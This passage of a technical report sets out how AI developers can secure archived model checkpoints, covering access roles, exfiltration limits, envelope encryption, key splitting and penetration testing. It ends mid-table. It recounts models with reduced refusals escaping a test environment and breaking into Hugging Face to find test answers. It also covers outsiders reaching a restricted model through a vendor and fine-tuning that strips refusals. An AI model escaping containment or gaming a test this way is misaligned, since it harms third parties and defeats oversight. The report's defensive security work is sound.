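If unlearning reduced a model's accuracy from 60 to 30 percent, a score comparing the two is 0.5. Without the accuracy from before unlearning, an auditor cannot tell whether unlearning halved the model's knowledge or the model never had much. Tests of how long a safeguard lasts have the same problem, because they usually measure how much fine-tuning it takes to return the model to its earlier level.

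Both measures require the older model's scores, but not necessarily its weights. An auditor can test both versions on the developer's servers and record the scores while the older one still exists. Those scores are not enough if someone later invents a better test or doubts that the developer supplied the right file. Keeping the weights would allow a new test, but it would also preserve the copy that avoids the safeguard.

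If a developer filtered the training data from the start, its older checkpoints also lack the removed knowledge, so an auditor would need an unfiltered model for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues describe this problem with Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

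Training a full-size model on unfiltered data just for an audit would be very expensive and would create the hazardous file that filtering was meant to prevent. A safer substitute is to train pairs of smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Comparing them shows whether the filter works and how its effect changes with model size, though the auditor still has to extrapolate to the full-size model.

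## Controlling who can load archived models

An auditor can test an old checkpoint only if someone loads it, and anyone who can query the loaded model can also misuse it without copying its weights. Delaney and colleagues treat misuse by insiders, copying of weights, and sabotage of the company's research as three separate harms. Whoever maintains an archive therefore has to control what people do with a model as well as where its file goes.

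### Five kinds of permission

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count the employees and contractors who can query a model, fine-tune it, or access its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. An archive also needs permissions for seeing that a checkpoint exists and for deleting it.

A dishonest employee could use a list of helpful-only models to learn which files to look for, so the catalogue that researchers search can leave out the most hazardous ones. Anyone with a reason to use one of those files can ask the archive's keeper.

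Permission to query a model lets someone use the abilities it already has. An employee who can query the release model may get little more than a customer does, but one who can query a helpful-only model gets answers that no customer can get.

Anyone who can freely fine-tune the release model can turn it into something close to a helpful-only model, because a few hundred dollars of training can remove its refusals. The keeper should therefore apply the same rules to fine-tuning the release model as to loading the helpful-only one. Any weights produced by fine-tuning should stay inside the archive, not in the researcher's own storage.

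Almost nobody should have permission to copy a checkpoint, because the developer cannot recall a copy that has left its control. An employee who can delete a checkpoint can destroy evidence that an auditor needs, so deletion should require two people and a delay in which others can object.

The division below keeps the people who approve access apart from the people who use it.

| Role | Know it exists | Query | Fine-tune | Copy | Delete |
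|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive's keeper | All files | No | No | Can propose | Can propose |
| Researcher | Files the project needs | For an approved project | Only if the project requires it | No | No |
| Tester of dangerous abilities | Files in the test | Yes, including helpful-only models | Only to imitate an attacker | No | No |
| Outside evaluator | Files in the test | On the developer's systems | On the developer's systems | No | No |
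| Storage administrator | File numbers only | No | No | Encrypted files, after approval | After approval |
| Two approvers, from security and research | Files in the request | No | No | Approve together | Approve together |

A small company may not be able to fill six roles. Even there, nobody should approve their own request.

### RAND's measures from SL2 to SL4

At SL2, only employees who need a sensitive asset can access it, although RAND counts the whole relevant development team among them. They connect through the internal network and prove who they are with a hardware security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. The system requires the key at every interaction or after a short period, such as 60 seconds, and records each interaction in a log that nobody can edit.

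These measures make it hard to pose as an employee and easy to find out later who loaded which model, but they do little to stop employees from abusing their legitimate access. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks at SL2 but does not include them among the threats that level addresses.

SL3 does address insiders. Even authorized users can no longer read the weights directly and have to work through a narrow software interface, for which RAND suggests three designs:

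- The security team approves a small set of functions, such as one that takes in text and returns text. Each needs careful checking, because a function that returns a single weight will return all of them to someone who runs it often enough.
- Researchers run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data can leave.
- Researchers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that nobody can enter or leave with a storage device.

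These restrictions hinder research. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, so it doesn't work with any of the three designs without modification.

RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 use an isolated computer, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. An archive can meet the stricter limit more easily because few people need an old checkpoint in any given month.

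SL3 also introduces multi-party authorization. Two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights, and several, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, such as by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. The rule protects against one dishonest employee and against a hacker with one stolen account. If each approver would let through one bad request in 20, two who judge independently would let through one in 400. The second approval adds nothing if that approver signs only because the first did, so the two should review the request separately.

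The last part of SL3 is an insider-threat program. The company checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worth encouraging, but it would miss most cases.

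The safety chapter of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has similar measures for unreleased models. Developers explicitly authorize each person and program and check the list at least every six months. That is too long for an archive, because a tester with two weeks of work could keep access to a helpful-only model for six months. Each permission should have its own end date.

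At SL4, the weights are kept in storage that is physically separate from other systems and has only a few defined connections. Hardware limits the total data that can leave through these connections, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise the limit. Changes to the interface's code wait at least 24 hours for review. Without that delay, someone with several stolen accounts could propose and approve a change overnight.

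### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

The time needed to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 2 TB checkpoint, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 4.4 hours to copy at 1 Gbit/s. At 10 Mbit/s it takes 18.5 days, which gives the security team more than two weeks to notice. RAND's example limit for SL4 is far stricter, allowing no more than 5 percent of the weights' size to leave in a year. For this model that is 100 GB a year, or an average of about 25 kbit/s.

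A thief can shorten these times by compressing the model first. RAND advises assuming 4 bits per weight. At that precision, a trillion-parameter model shrinks to 0.5 TB and may still perform well.

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 TB checkpoint | Same model at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 5 years |

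Part of a model might also be enough for a thief, so RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory.

The limit on how much data can be taken out has to cover all users together. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might take out 1 GB a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. One researcher would need almost 42 years to remove a 500 GB copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. For the same design, RAND also suggests keeping the total taken out each year below 1 percent of the weights' size. The keeper should enforce that total as well as the individual quotas.

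RAND's experts were also divided on output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Limits obstruct legitimate work less at an archive, which mostly needs to send out test results, than at a public service, which sends answers to customers all day. A hundred thousand answers of 2,000 characters each come to about 200 MB, which a 25 kbit/s connection can carry in less than a day. The limit also stops legitimate transfers of whole checkpoints, so the processors that run the tests must be inside the boundary.

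Limiting how much a model can output does almost nothing against misuse, because written instructions for a weapon could take up less space than a photograph. The only way to address that danger is to control who can query the model and record what they ask.

### What developers say about their controls

In 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls under ASL-3, the third level of its safety standard. They include two-party authorization for access to weights, limits on which programs can run on company devices, and "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold weights. In a longer report on the standard, Anthropic wrote that the security measures protect against non-state attackers and that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

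Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", according to its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote. Anthropic's two-party rule may well stop an ordinary employee acting alone, but the company does not claim it can stop one who works with a foreign intelligence service.

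Delaney and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which mentions helpful-only versions saved during training. Anthropic used one in a trial measuring how much the model helped people with virology protocols. People other than the few specialists who made a helpful-only model can therefore have permission to query it.

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misbehaviour by models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of measures for internal uses with a "significant risk of the model undermining human control", but that passage doesn't address which employees can load the model.

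None of these statements gives the number of people who can load a helpful-only model. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report that number to regulators in a confidential annex, since details of the defences could help a malicious insider. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go further than current industry practice. Until developers adopt them, outsiders can compare companies' written policies but not how tightly each company restricts access.

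### Giving evaluators access without a copy

Restricting helpful-only models conflicts with Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter, which gives evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Evaluators may also get internal data such as activations, the signals that pass between a model's layers. Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Under the Code, a suitable period for most tests is at least 20 business days, so outsiders could query a helpful-only model for a month.

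The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Code calls for giving outside evaluators access to a model, which developers can do without handing over a copy. It also requires the evaluators to have their own security procedures and keeps background checks in force. A developer can meet all of these requirements by running the tests on its own machines.

The auditor first has to confirm that the developer has loaded the right file. If the developer gave the auditor the checkpoint's hash when the checkpoint was saved during training, the auditor can have the hash recomputed before the test and compare the two. The auditor then sends questions and test programs through a connection that carries data only inward. The programs run beside the model, and the results leave through the limited connection.

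Any study of the model's internal workings must also run inside. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a 1,000-token answer generates 3.2 GB of activations, enough to use up more than three months of RAND's individual quota. If the auditor fine-tunes the model to measure how much training it takes to remove a safeguard, the altered weights also stay inside until the developer deletes them.

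The auditor still has to trust the machine that computes the hash, though confidential computing can reduce this problem. Logging is harder to settle because RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction, but the Code bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. That restriction is sensible, since a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to do well on them. One compromise is to let the security team see times, accounts and amounts of data, but not the contents unless an alarm goes off. The evaluator would have to agree to this before the test.

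### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, Davies relays Bloomberg's account of the outsiders, mentioned earlier, who used it through a vendor. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. They tried several ways to get in before succeeding, then used the model regularly.

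Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the vendor's environment. Later findings could contradict this early statement, but there is no known theft of the weights.

Encrypting the weights or limiting outgoing data would not have prevented this. A developer that gives a vendor access depends on the vendor to control who uses it. The developer can reduce that dependence by giving each vendor employee a separate account and hardware key, accepting connections only from approved machines, and ending access when the work ends. For an archived helpful-only model, it is simpler to give vendors no continuing access and have evaluators apply to use the model on the developer's own systems for a fixed period.

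### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face described earlier. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. Both models had reduced refusals for hacking requests, and OpenAI ran them without the filters it uses with customers. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, this remains the most severe incident of its kind that the company has found.

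Staff were using their permissions properly, to run an approved kind of test for a legitimate purpose, when the models caused this harm. When a loaded model can act by itself, approving the right people to load it is therefore not enough. The machines it runs on must also limit what it can access.

The company had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. The models broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

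OpenAI describes the clean-up in its technical report on the incident. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys.

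That checkpoint was discovered six days after OpenAI had locked the weights it knew about. If an archive kept a registry that recorded each file's parent, its staff could list all related checkpoints in minutes, provided that the entries were complete.

OpenAI has since barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through other services. It also runs them in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network limits. Responders are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is a judgement in hindsight, and the June alert shows that monitoring helps only if the people who receive the warning stop the test.

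Testers may also be able to leave more safeguards in place, since a test that requires a model without refusals can sometimes still include instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI restored the instructions and surrounding software it uses with customers, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold.

### A sample request to load a helpful-only model

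Suppose a team that tests biological risks wants to know whether a new model gives more dangerous help than last year's, and last year's helpful-only model is in the archive. The procedure below combines RAND's SL3 rules with a few SL4 measures and OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

1. The team's leader applies. The application names the checkpoint, the question, three testers, the permission they need (to query only), the amount of data they expect to take out, and an end date ten working days after loading. It also explains why the release model or last year's recorded scores would not be enough.
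2. A security officer and a research manager, both from outside the team, review the application separately. Either can refuse it, and the software will not go further until both have approved it with their hardware keys.
3. The request waits 24 hours, during which the keeper or the head of security can object.
4. The keeper checks the file's hash and loads the model onto processors inside the archive's boundary, once two other people have released the encryption key. The working copy gets its own registry entry and expiry date.
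5. An engineer sets the output limit to the amount in the application, then tries to reach the internet and to exceed the limit. Testing starts only if both attempts fail.
6. The testers sign in with their own hardware keys. A monitor from outside the team follows the log, reads a random sample of the conversations, and can stop the model without asking anyone. If nobody can explain a serious alert within 30 minutes, the monitor must stop it.
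7. The scores leave through the limited connection. Answers with dangerous details stay inside, where a biologist with permission to read them does the marking.
8. On the end date, the software withdraws the testers' permissions and shuts the model down. The keeper deletes the working copy and any temporary files, and a second person confirms the deletion and compares the log with the application. If the team needs more time, it has to apply again.

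## Encrypting the archive and managing its keys

In the sample request, nobody can load the model until two people release its encryption key. Until then, the checkpoint is encrypted at rest, meaning it is stored as ciphertext that looks like random data to anyone without the key. This protects the weights if a thief gets the storage but not the key. The discarded hard drives and poorly guarded backups described earlier would have been almost worthless to a thief if their owners had encrypted them and kept the keys elsewhere.

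How well encryption protects an archive depends largely on who controls the keys. Many cloud services encrypt every file by default but decrypt it automatically for anyone with permission to read it. This protects the files if someone steals a disk from the data centre. It would not have helped in the Microsoft exposure, because the token gave outsiders permission to read the files. Archive operators can protect against such a mistake by encrypting each checkpoint before uploading it and keeping the keys outside the storage service.

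Encryption at rest makes the approval rules harder to bypass, because a thief who copies a checkpoint file directly gets only ciphertext. It does not stop anyone who can make the system decrypt the file, such as an approved tester, a hacker using the tester's account, or an administrator who can change the software that loads checkpoints. The approval rules have to guard against misuse by these people.

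### A separate key for each checkpoint

The usual design, envelope encryption, has two layers of keys. A data key encrypts a checkpoint, and a master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that uses keys internally and resists attempts to extract them. Storing a checkpoint takes four steps:

1. The archive's software generates a random 256-bit data key for that checkpoint alone.
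2. It encrypts the checkpoint with the data key, normally using AES, the standard cipher for large amounts of data.
3. It sends the data key to the HSM, which wraps it with the master key and returns the wrapped version.
4. The software stores the wrapped key and erases the unwrapped one from memory.

To open the checkpoint, the software sends the wrapped key back to the HSM. If the request has the required approvals, the HSM unwraps the key and passes it to the machine that will run the model. The approvers never see either key.

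Using one key for the whole archive would be simpler, but every machine that ran a test would receive the key to every file. A leak from any one machine would expose all ninety milestones of the trillion-parameter run and the helpful-only model. Replacing that key would require re-encrypting 180 TB, which takes about 50 hours at 1 GB per second. With envelope encryption, replacing the master key only requires rewrapping ninety data keys of 32 bytes each.

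Anyone who can send unlimited requests to the HSM can still open every checkpoint. The keeper can reduce this risk by giving the helpful-only model its own master key and limiting how quickly the HSM unwraps data keys. An archive of ninety checkpoints that opens two a month could set the limit at one a day, so an attacker would need three months to open them all.

### Splitting the master key among custodians

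The master key needs a backup in case the HSM fails, but anyone who steals a complete backup can unwrap every data key. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key into shares held by different custodians. In a three-of-five scheme, any three custodians can restore the key, but two together learn nothing about it.

The standard way to split a key among five custodians so that any three can recover it relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. If the key is 7, the software picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five shares are the curve's heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three custodians can work out the curve and find its height at x = 0, which is the key. Many parabolas pass through any two of the points, so two custodians cannot tell which is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of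 arithmetic that keeps two shares from giving even partial clues to the key.

The table assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing their copy or share in a year and a 5 percent chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Backup lost | Backup stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five complete copies | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five shares, all needed | 23% | 0.00003% |
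| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If three of the five custodians become unavailable, the other two cannot restore the key. This does no immediate harm while the HSM still works, because the keeper can use it to issue new shares. If the HSM has failed too, every checkpoint protected by that master key is lost, even though the ciphertext is intact.

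Losses also build up over time. If nobody replaced missing shares for ten years, the chance of losing the backup would rise from 0.1 to 32 percent. Checking the shares every year and replacing any that are missing would keep the ten-year figure near 1 percent. The custodians should work in different places and teams, since one fire or one round of redundancies could otherwise remove three at once.

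### What RAND and the EU Code require

The table gives the encryption requirements in RAND's scale and in the EU Code's security appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

| Standard | Stored weights | Keys | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | 128-bit encryption | – | – |
| RAND SL2 | 256-bit encryption | Key management system | – |
| RAND SL4 | As SL2 | As SL2 | Confidential computing |
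| EU Code | 256-bit encryption | Protected storage | Decrypted only into non-persistent memory |

A key management system stores encryption keys apart from the data and controls who can use the keys. Envelope encryption with a hardware security module (HSM) is a strong version of this.

Even a 128-bit key is impractical to guess. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about 11 trillion years. A 256-bit key adds a margin of safety against future computers and flaws in the cipher.

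The Code's memory rule may protect an archive more than the longer key does. Non-persistent memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a test that follows the rule leaves no readable weights on the evaluation cluster's disks. Following the rule with a 2 TB model takes at least eleven processors with 192 GB of memory each, and administrators have to stop the operating system from saving memory to disk when memory runs short or the system crashes.

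An archive can go well beyond these requirements. RAND assumes that leading models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Servers running a released model also need to receive their keys automatically whenever they restart. Retrieving an archived checkpoint, by contrast, can take a day, which gives people time to approve the request and fetch the file. The developer can also have separate teams control the ciphertext and the HSM, so that a dishonest administrator on either team cannot decrypt a checkpoint alone.

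### Offline media or networked storage

The best use of that extra time is to keep checkpoints on media disconnected from any network, such as magnetic tape. A tape in the common LTO-9 format holds 18 TB, so ten tapes could hold all ninety 2 TB milestones. Reading one checkpoint takes about an hour and a half.

| | Networked vault | Tape on a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Theft over the network | Possible if a thief finds a flaw or steals an account | Impossible until someone loads the tape |
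| Physical theft | Hard, because the files are spread over many disks | Easier, because one cartridge can hold nine checkpoints |
| Time to open | Minutes | Hours or days |
| Checking that files are intact | Automatic and frequent | Someone has to load each tape |
| Evidence of copying | Access logs | Handling records and seals |

Tape's main weakness is physical theft. Encryption at rest protects well against this, but the tapes and the key shares need to be stored in different places. Combining tape with encryption also protects against a remote attacker who has taken over the HSM, since the attacker could unwrap the keys but would have no ciphertext to decrypt.

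Tape suits hazardous files that are rarely used, such as a helpful-only model that the developer tests once a year, or a base model from before unlearning. It does not suit recent training states needed for recovery, or files that people use often, which would be online most of the time anyway. The keeper needs a second tape in case the first fails, a working drive that can read the format, and a schedule for copying old tapes to new ones.

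### Erasing a checkpoint by destroying its key

Deleting a checkpoint normally means finding every copy, including those on tapes and in old backups. Cryptographic erasure destroys the encryption key instead, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, even in forgotten backups. Unencrypted copies, including those decrypted for use, remain usable, as do compressed or fine-tuned versions encrypted under other keys.

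The keeper also has to destroy every copy of the key, which envelope encryption can make difficult. Many systems store the wrapped data key beside the file, so each backup of the checkpoint includes it. If one wrapped copy survives and the HSM can still unwrap it, the checkpoint can still be decrypted. A keeper who expects to erase checkpoints individually should store wrapped keys separately, in a system whose own backups expire on a known date. The keeper could also give a particularly hazardous checkpoint its own master key, and destroy that key to erase the checkpoint.

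Destroying a master key means erasing it from every HSM and destroying enough shares that nobody can restore it. In a three-of-five scheme, destroying three shares would be enough in principle, but destroying all five is safer because a custodian may have secretly copied one. Proving that this happened is a separate problem for the people who test the archive's protections.

A saboteur could make the archive unreadable in seconds by destroying its keys. Destroying a key should therefore require at least the same two approvals and delay as deleting a file.

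### Ciphertext copied today

Cryptographic erasure also depends on the cipher staying secure for as long as any ciphertext survives, as does the protection of a file already stolen in encrypted form. An attacker can copy ciphertext now and wait for a way to read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

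Few checkpoints need protection for decades, since open models are likely to overtake most of them much sooner. The exceptions are checkpoints with hazardous knowledge that open models still lack, and those that have memorised private data. For most of the archive, a break in the encryption within the next few years would matter much more than one in 2060.

AES-256, the version of AES with 256-bit keys, looks safe over that period. The NSA still specifies it for national security systems. A large quantum computer could in theory find a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which would leave AES-256 about as strong as AES-128 is today.

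AI has improved one type of attack on AES, but not enough to threaten stored files. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by Claude Mythos Preview, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind. It works on a weakened AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, while AES-256 has fourteen. The attacker would also need the owner to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) inputs of the attacker's choice. All ninety milestones together contain only about 10^13 blocks of data, and the attacker chose none of them.

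The method of protecting the data keys is a more likely weak point. AES uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. With public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. An archive depends on them if it wraps data keys with a public key, or if an ordinary secure connection carries a data key from the HSM to the machine running the model. An attacker who recorded that connection and copied the encrypted checkpoint could later use such a computer to break the connection's encryption, recover the 32-byte data key, and decrypt the checkpoint without attacking AES.

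### The weaknesses reported in December 2026

That threat became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers.

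In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), an outside expert, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The agency told organisations to look for every standard elliptic curve except the larger ones, but did not list RSA. Valsorda thinks RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger curve P-384 might do as temporary substitutes.

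Others are less confident about RSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company included in the confidential briefings, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. It also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. None of these accounts describes the attack or the resources it requires, so the evidence against 256-bit curves is strong but indirect.

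There is no public sign that the discoveries affect AES-256. The official remedy is to replace public-key methods, which would not fix a flaw in AES. However, the companies have not explicitly ruled out such a flaw.

A keeper can avoid the argument over RSA by wrapping data keys with AES-256 inside the HSM, which requires no public-key methods. Where the archive does need a public-key method, such as for connections between machines, it can use ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for exchanging keys. Valsorda recommends hybrid connections that combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker must break both to read the traffic. On 30 November Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, but Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to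 that research.

Rewrapping a data key does not protect it if an attacker has already copied the old wrapped key. If that could have happened, the keeper should also re-encrypt the checkpoint under a new data key, so that an attacker who later steals the ciphertext cannot decrypt it with the old one. If the attacker already has both the ciphertext and the wrapped key, the keeper cannot protect that copy.

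In its June 2026 memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, the White House told federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. An archive with ninety data keys can move even sooner if its equipment supports the new methods. PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC* lists encryption for stored data among the categories in which post-quantum products are already widely available.

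Older hardware may limit which keys the archive can use. Ordinary computers can protect keys in small chips called trusted platform modules. Most of those more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA with 2,048-bit keys, according to Garrett (2026) in *What do we do with keys?*. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in the chip may still be safer than a strong one on a disk. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows what breaking P-256 costs, so this is a reason to replace the hardware before moving the keys out of it.

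Researchers expect attacks on encryption to improve, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. Each registry entry should therefore record both the method and the key used to wrap the checkpoint's data key. The keeper could then find every file that depends on a newly broken method.

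### Protecting the weights while a model runs

Encryption at rest stops protecting a checkpoint once someone loads it, because ordinary processors need the decrypted weights to run the model. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by keeping them in an area of memory that the machine's administrators cannot read. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it has loaded. The HSM compares this record with a list of approved programs and releases the data key only if they match. If an administrator added a program for copying weights, the record would no longer match and the HSM would not release the key.

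Attestation is useful when an archive has to run a checkpoint on a cloud company's machines, and it lets an auditor confirm which program computed a file's hash. However, if an approved program has a flaw that reveals weights, its attestation will still match. Attestation also does not prevent misuse by an approved tester.

Confidential computing also requires the archive to trust the manufacturer's hardware design and the keys that sign the attestations. A large model runs on many processors, so the connections between them need protection too. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to extract secrets by attaching equipment to its memory, so the archive still needs guards and locked rooms.

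Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Wider use of confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. A secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device made specifically to protect weights from theft and misuse, ranked eighth. The module would resemble an HSM. It would keep the weights inside, accept questions and return answers, so even the machine running the test would never receive a data key or a readable copy.

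Building such a module is much harder than building an HSM, which stores small keys and performs short calculations. A module for a trillion-parameter model would have to hold up to 2 TB of weights and enough processors to run the model. An archive could be a good place to start, because a module too slow to serve millions of customers might be fast enough for a two-week test by three people.

The rankings are expert opinion and do not show that a module would work. Neither proposal was among the six that the experts considered most cost-effective, a list headed by a shared library of security guidance. The case for the module is strongest for the few checkpoints that a developer must keep usable for years and whose loss would do serious harm. It is weakest for old milestones that the developer could leave on tape or erase.

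## Testing the protections and responding to a loss

An archive with strict approval rules and well-kept keys can still lose a checkpoint that someone left on a test machine. The keeper needs to test each protection and have a plan for when one fails.

### Checking the registry and the keys

The keeper should check that every checkpoint file in storage has a registry entry and that every entry has a file. A file without an entry may be a stray copy. A missing file means that someone moved or deleted the checkpoint without recording it, or that a disk has failed.

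A search that finds no stray copies is reassuring only if it would have found them. To measure this, a colleague can hide 20 copies of an openly released model in places where researchers tend to leave files. If the search finds 18, it detects about 90 percent of such copies. Suppose the keeper had thought there was a 30 percent chance that one real stray copy existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

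0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent.

Repeating the same search would not lower this by much, because it would probably miss the same places. The 90 percent also applies only to copies left behind through carelessness, since deliberately hidden copies are harder to find.

The custodians of the master key should rehearse restoring it. In a rehearsal, three of the five restore the key inside a spare hardware security module, open one unimportant checkpoint and compare its hash with the one in the registry. Two rehearsals, one with custodians 1, 2 and 3 and another with 3, 4 and 5, test every share. Bringing real shares together gives someone a chance to steal the key, so the custodians should train with a practice key and restore the real one perhaps once a year.

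### Outside testers with an employee's access

In a penetration test, people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. At SL2, RAND requires an accredited outside organisation to run one before the developer considers the system secure. At SL3, the developer's own team tests continuously, including for physical break-ins, and the developer also hires an elite, well-funded outside team. The outside team sees the system's design and code, receives employee credentials, and can ask for any other access that would help it test other parts of the system.

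Testers need this access because a dishonest employee starts with much of it. A team that spends its whole budget getting past the login page learns little about what a researcher could steal. The testers could start with a researcher's account, then try again with a storage administrator's. Their target should be an openly released model with the same protections as the helpful-only one, so that a successful test does not create another dangerous copy. RAND first includes automated and manual attempts to extract weights at SL4, but an archive that uses a harmless target can start before reaching that level.

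SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each able to protect the system if the other fails completely. The testers test each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. For example, the testers could start with two valid approvals and see whether the limit on outgoing data still stops them from copying the file.

Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code's safety chapter, as published on the Future of Life Institute page, is less demanding about outside testing. It calls for independent reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and for frequent simulated attacks "as appropriate". However, it includes periodic tests of employees' integrity, which RAND introduces only at SL4. In such a test, someone might pose as a senior researcher and press an approver to sign a request without reading it.

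The appendix also calls for intrusion detection on all networks and devices, a team to respond to its alerts, rewards for people who find flaws in public-facing systems, and a secure channel for outsiders to report problems. The rewards do little for an archive that the public cannot reach. The reporting channel is more useful, since an outsider may be the first to notice a leaked checkpoint.

A test that finds no way in is weak evidence that the protections would stop attackers with more time. Ten testers working for two weeks have about a thirteenth of the time that a ten-person criminal group could spend in six months. Each test report should therefore state how many testers took part, how long they worked and what access they started with.

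### Decoy files

RAND's SL3 measures include decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access. Any attempt to read it raises an alarm. Most employees should not know which decoys exist. RAND acknowledges that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

Decoys are easy to make for an encrypted archive because a file of random data looks just like an encrypted checkpoint. If a vault holds ninety real files and ten decoys, a thief who copies five at random has a 42 percent chance of copying at least one decoy, and one who copies everything is certain to. An insider who knows which file to take will avoid them all. Decoys are a useful extra alarm against outsiders but weak protection against employees. The keeper also has to exclude backup and search programs from the alarm, or false alarms will soon lead staff to ignore it.

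### Signs that a control has failed

Archives are easier to monitor because their normal activity is light. If staff open two checkpoints a month, they can investigate every unexpected use of a key.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
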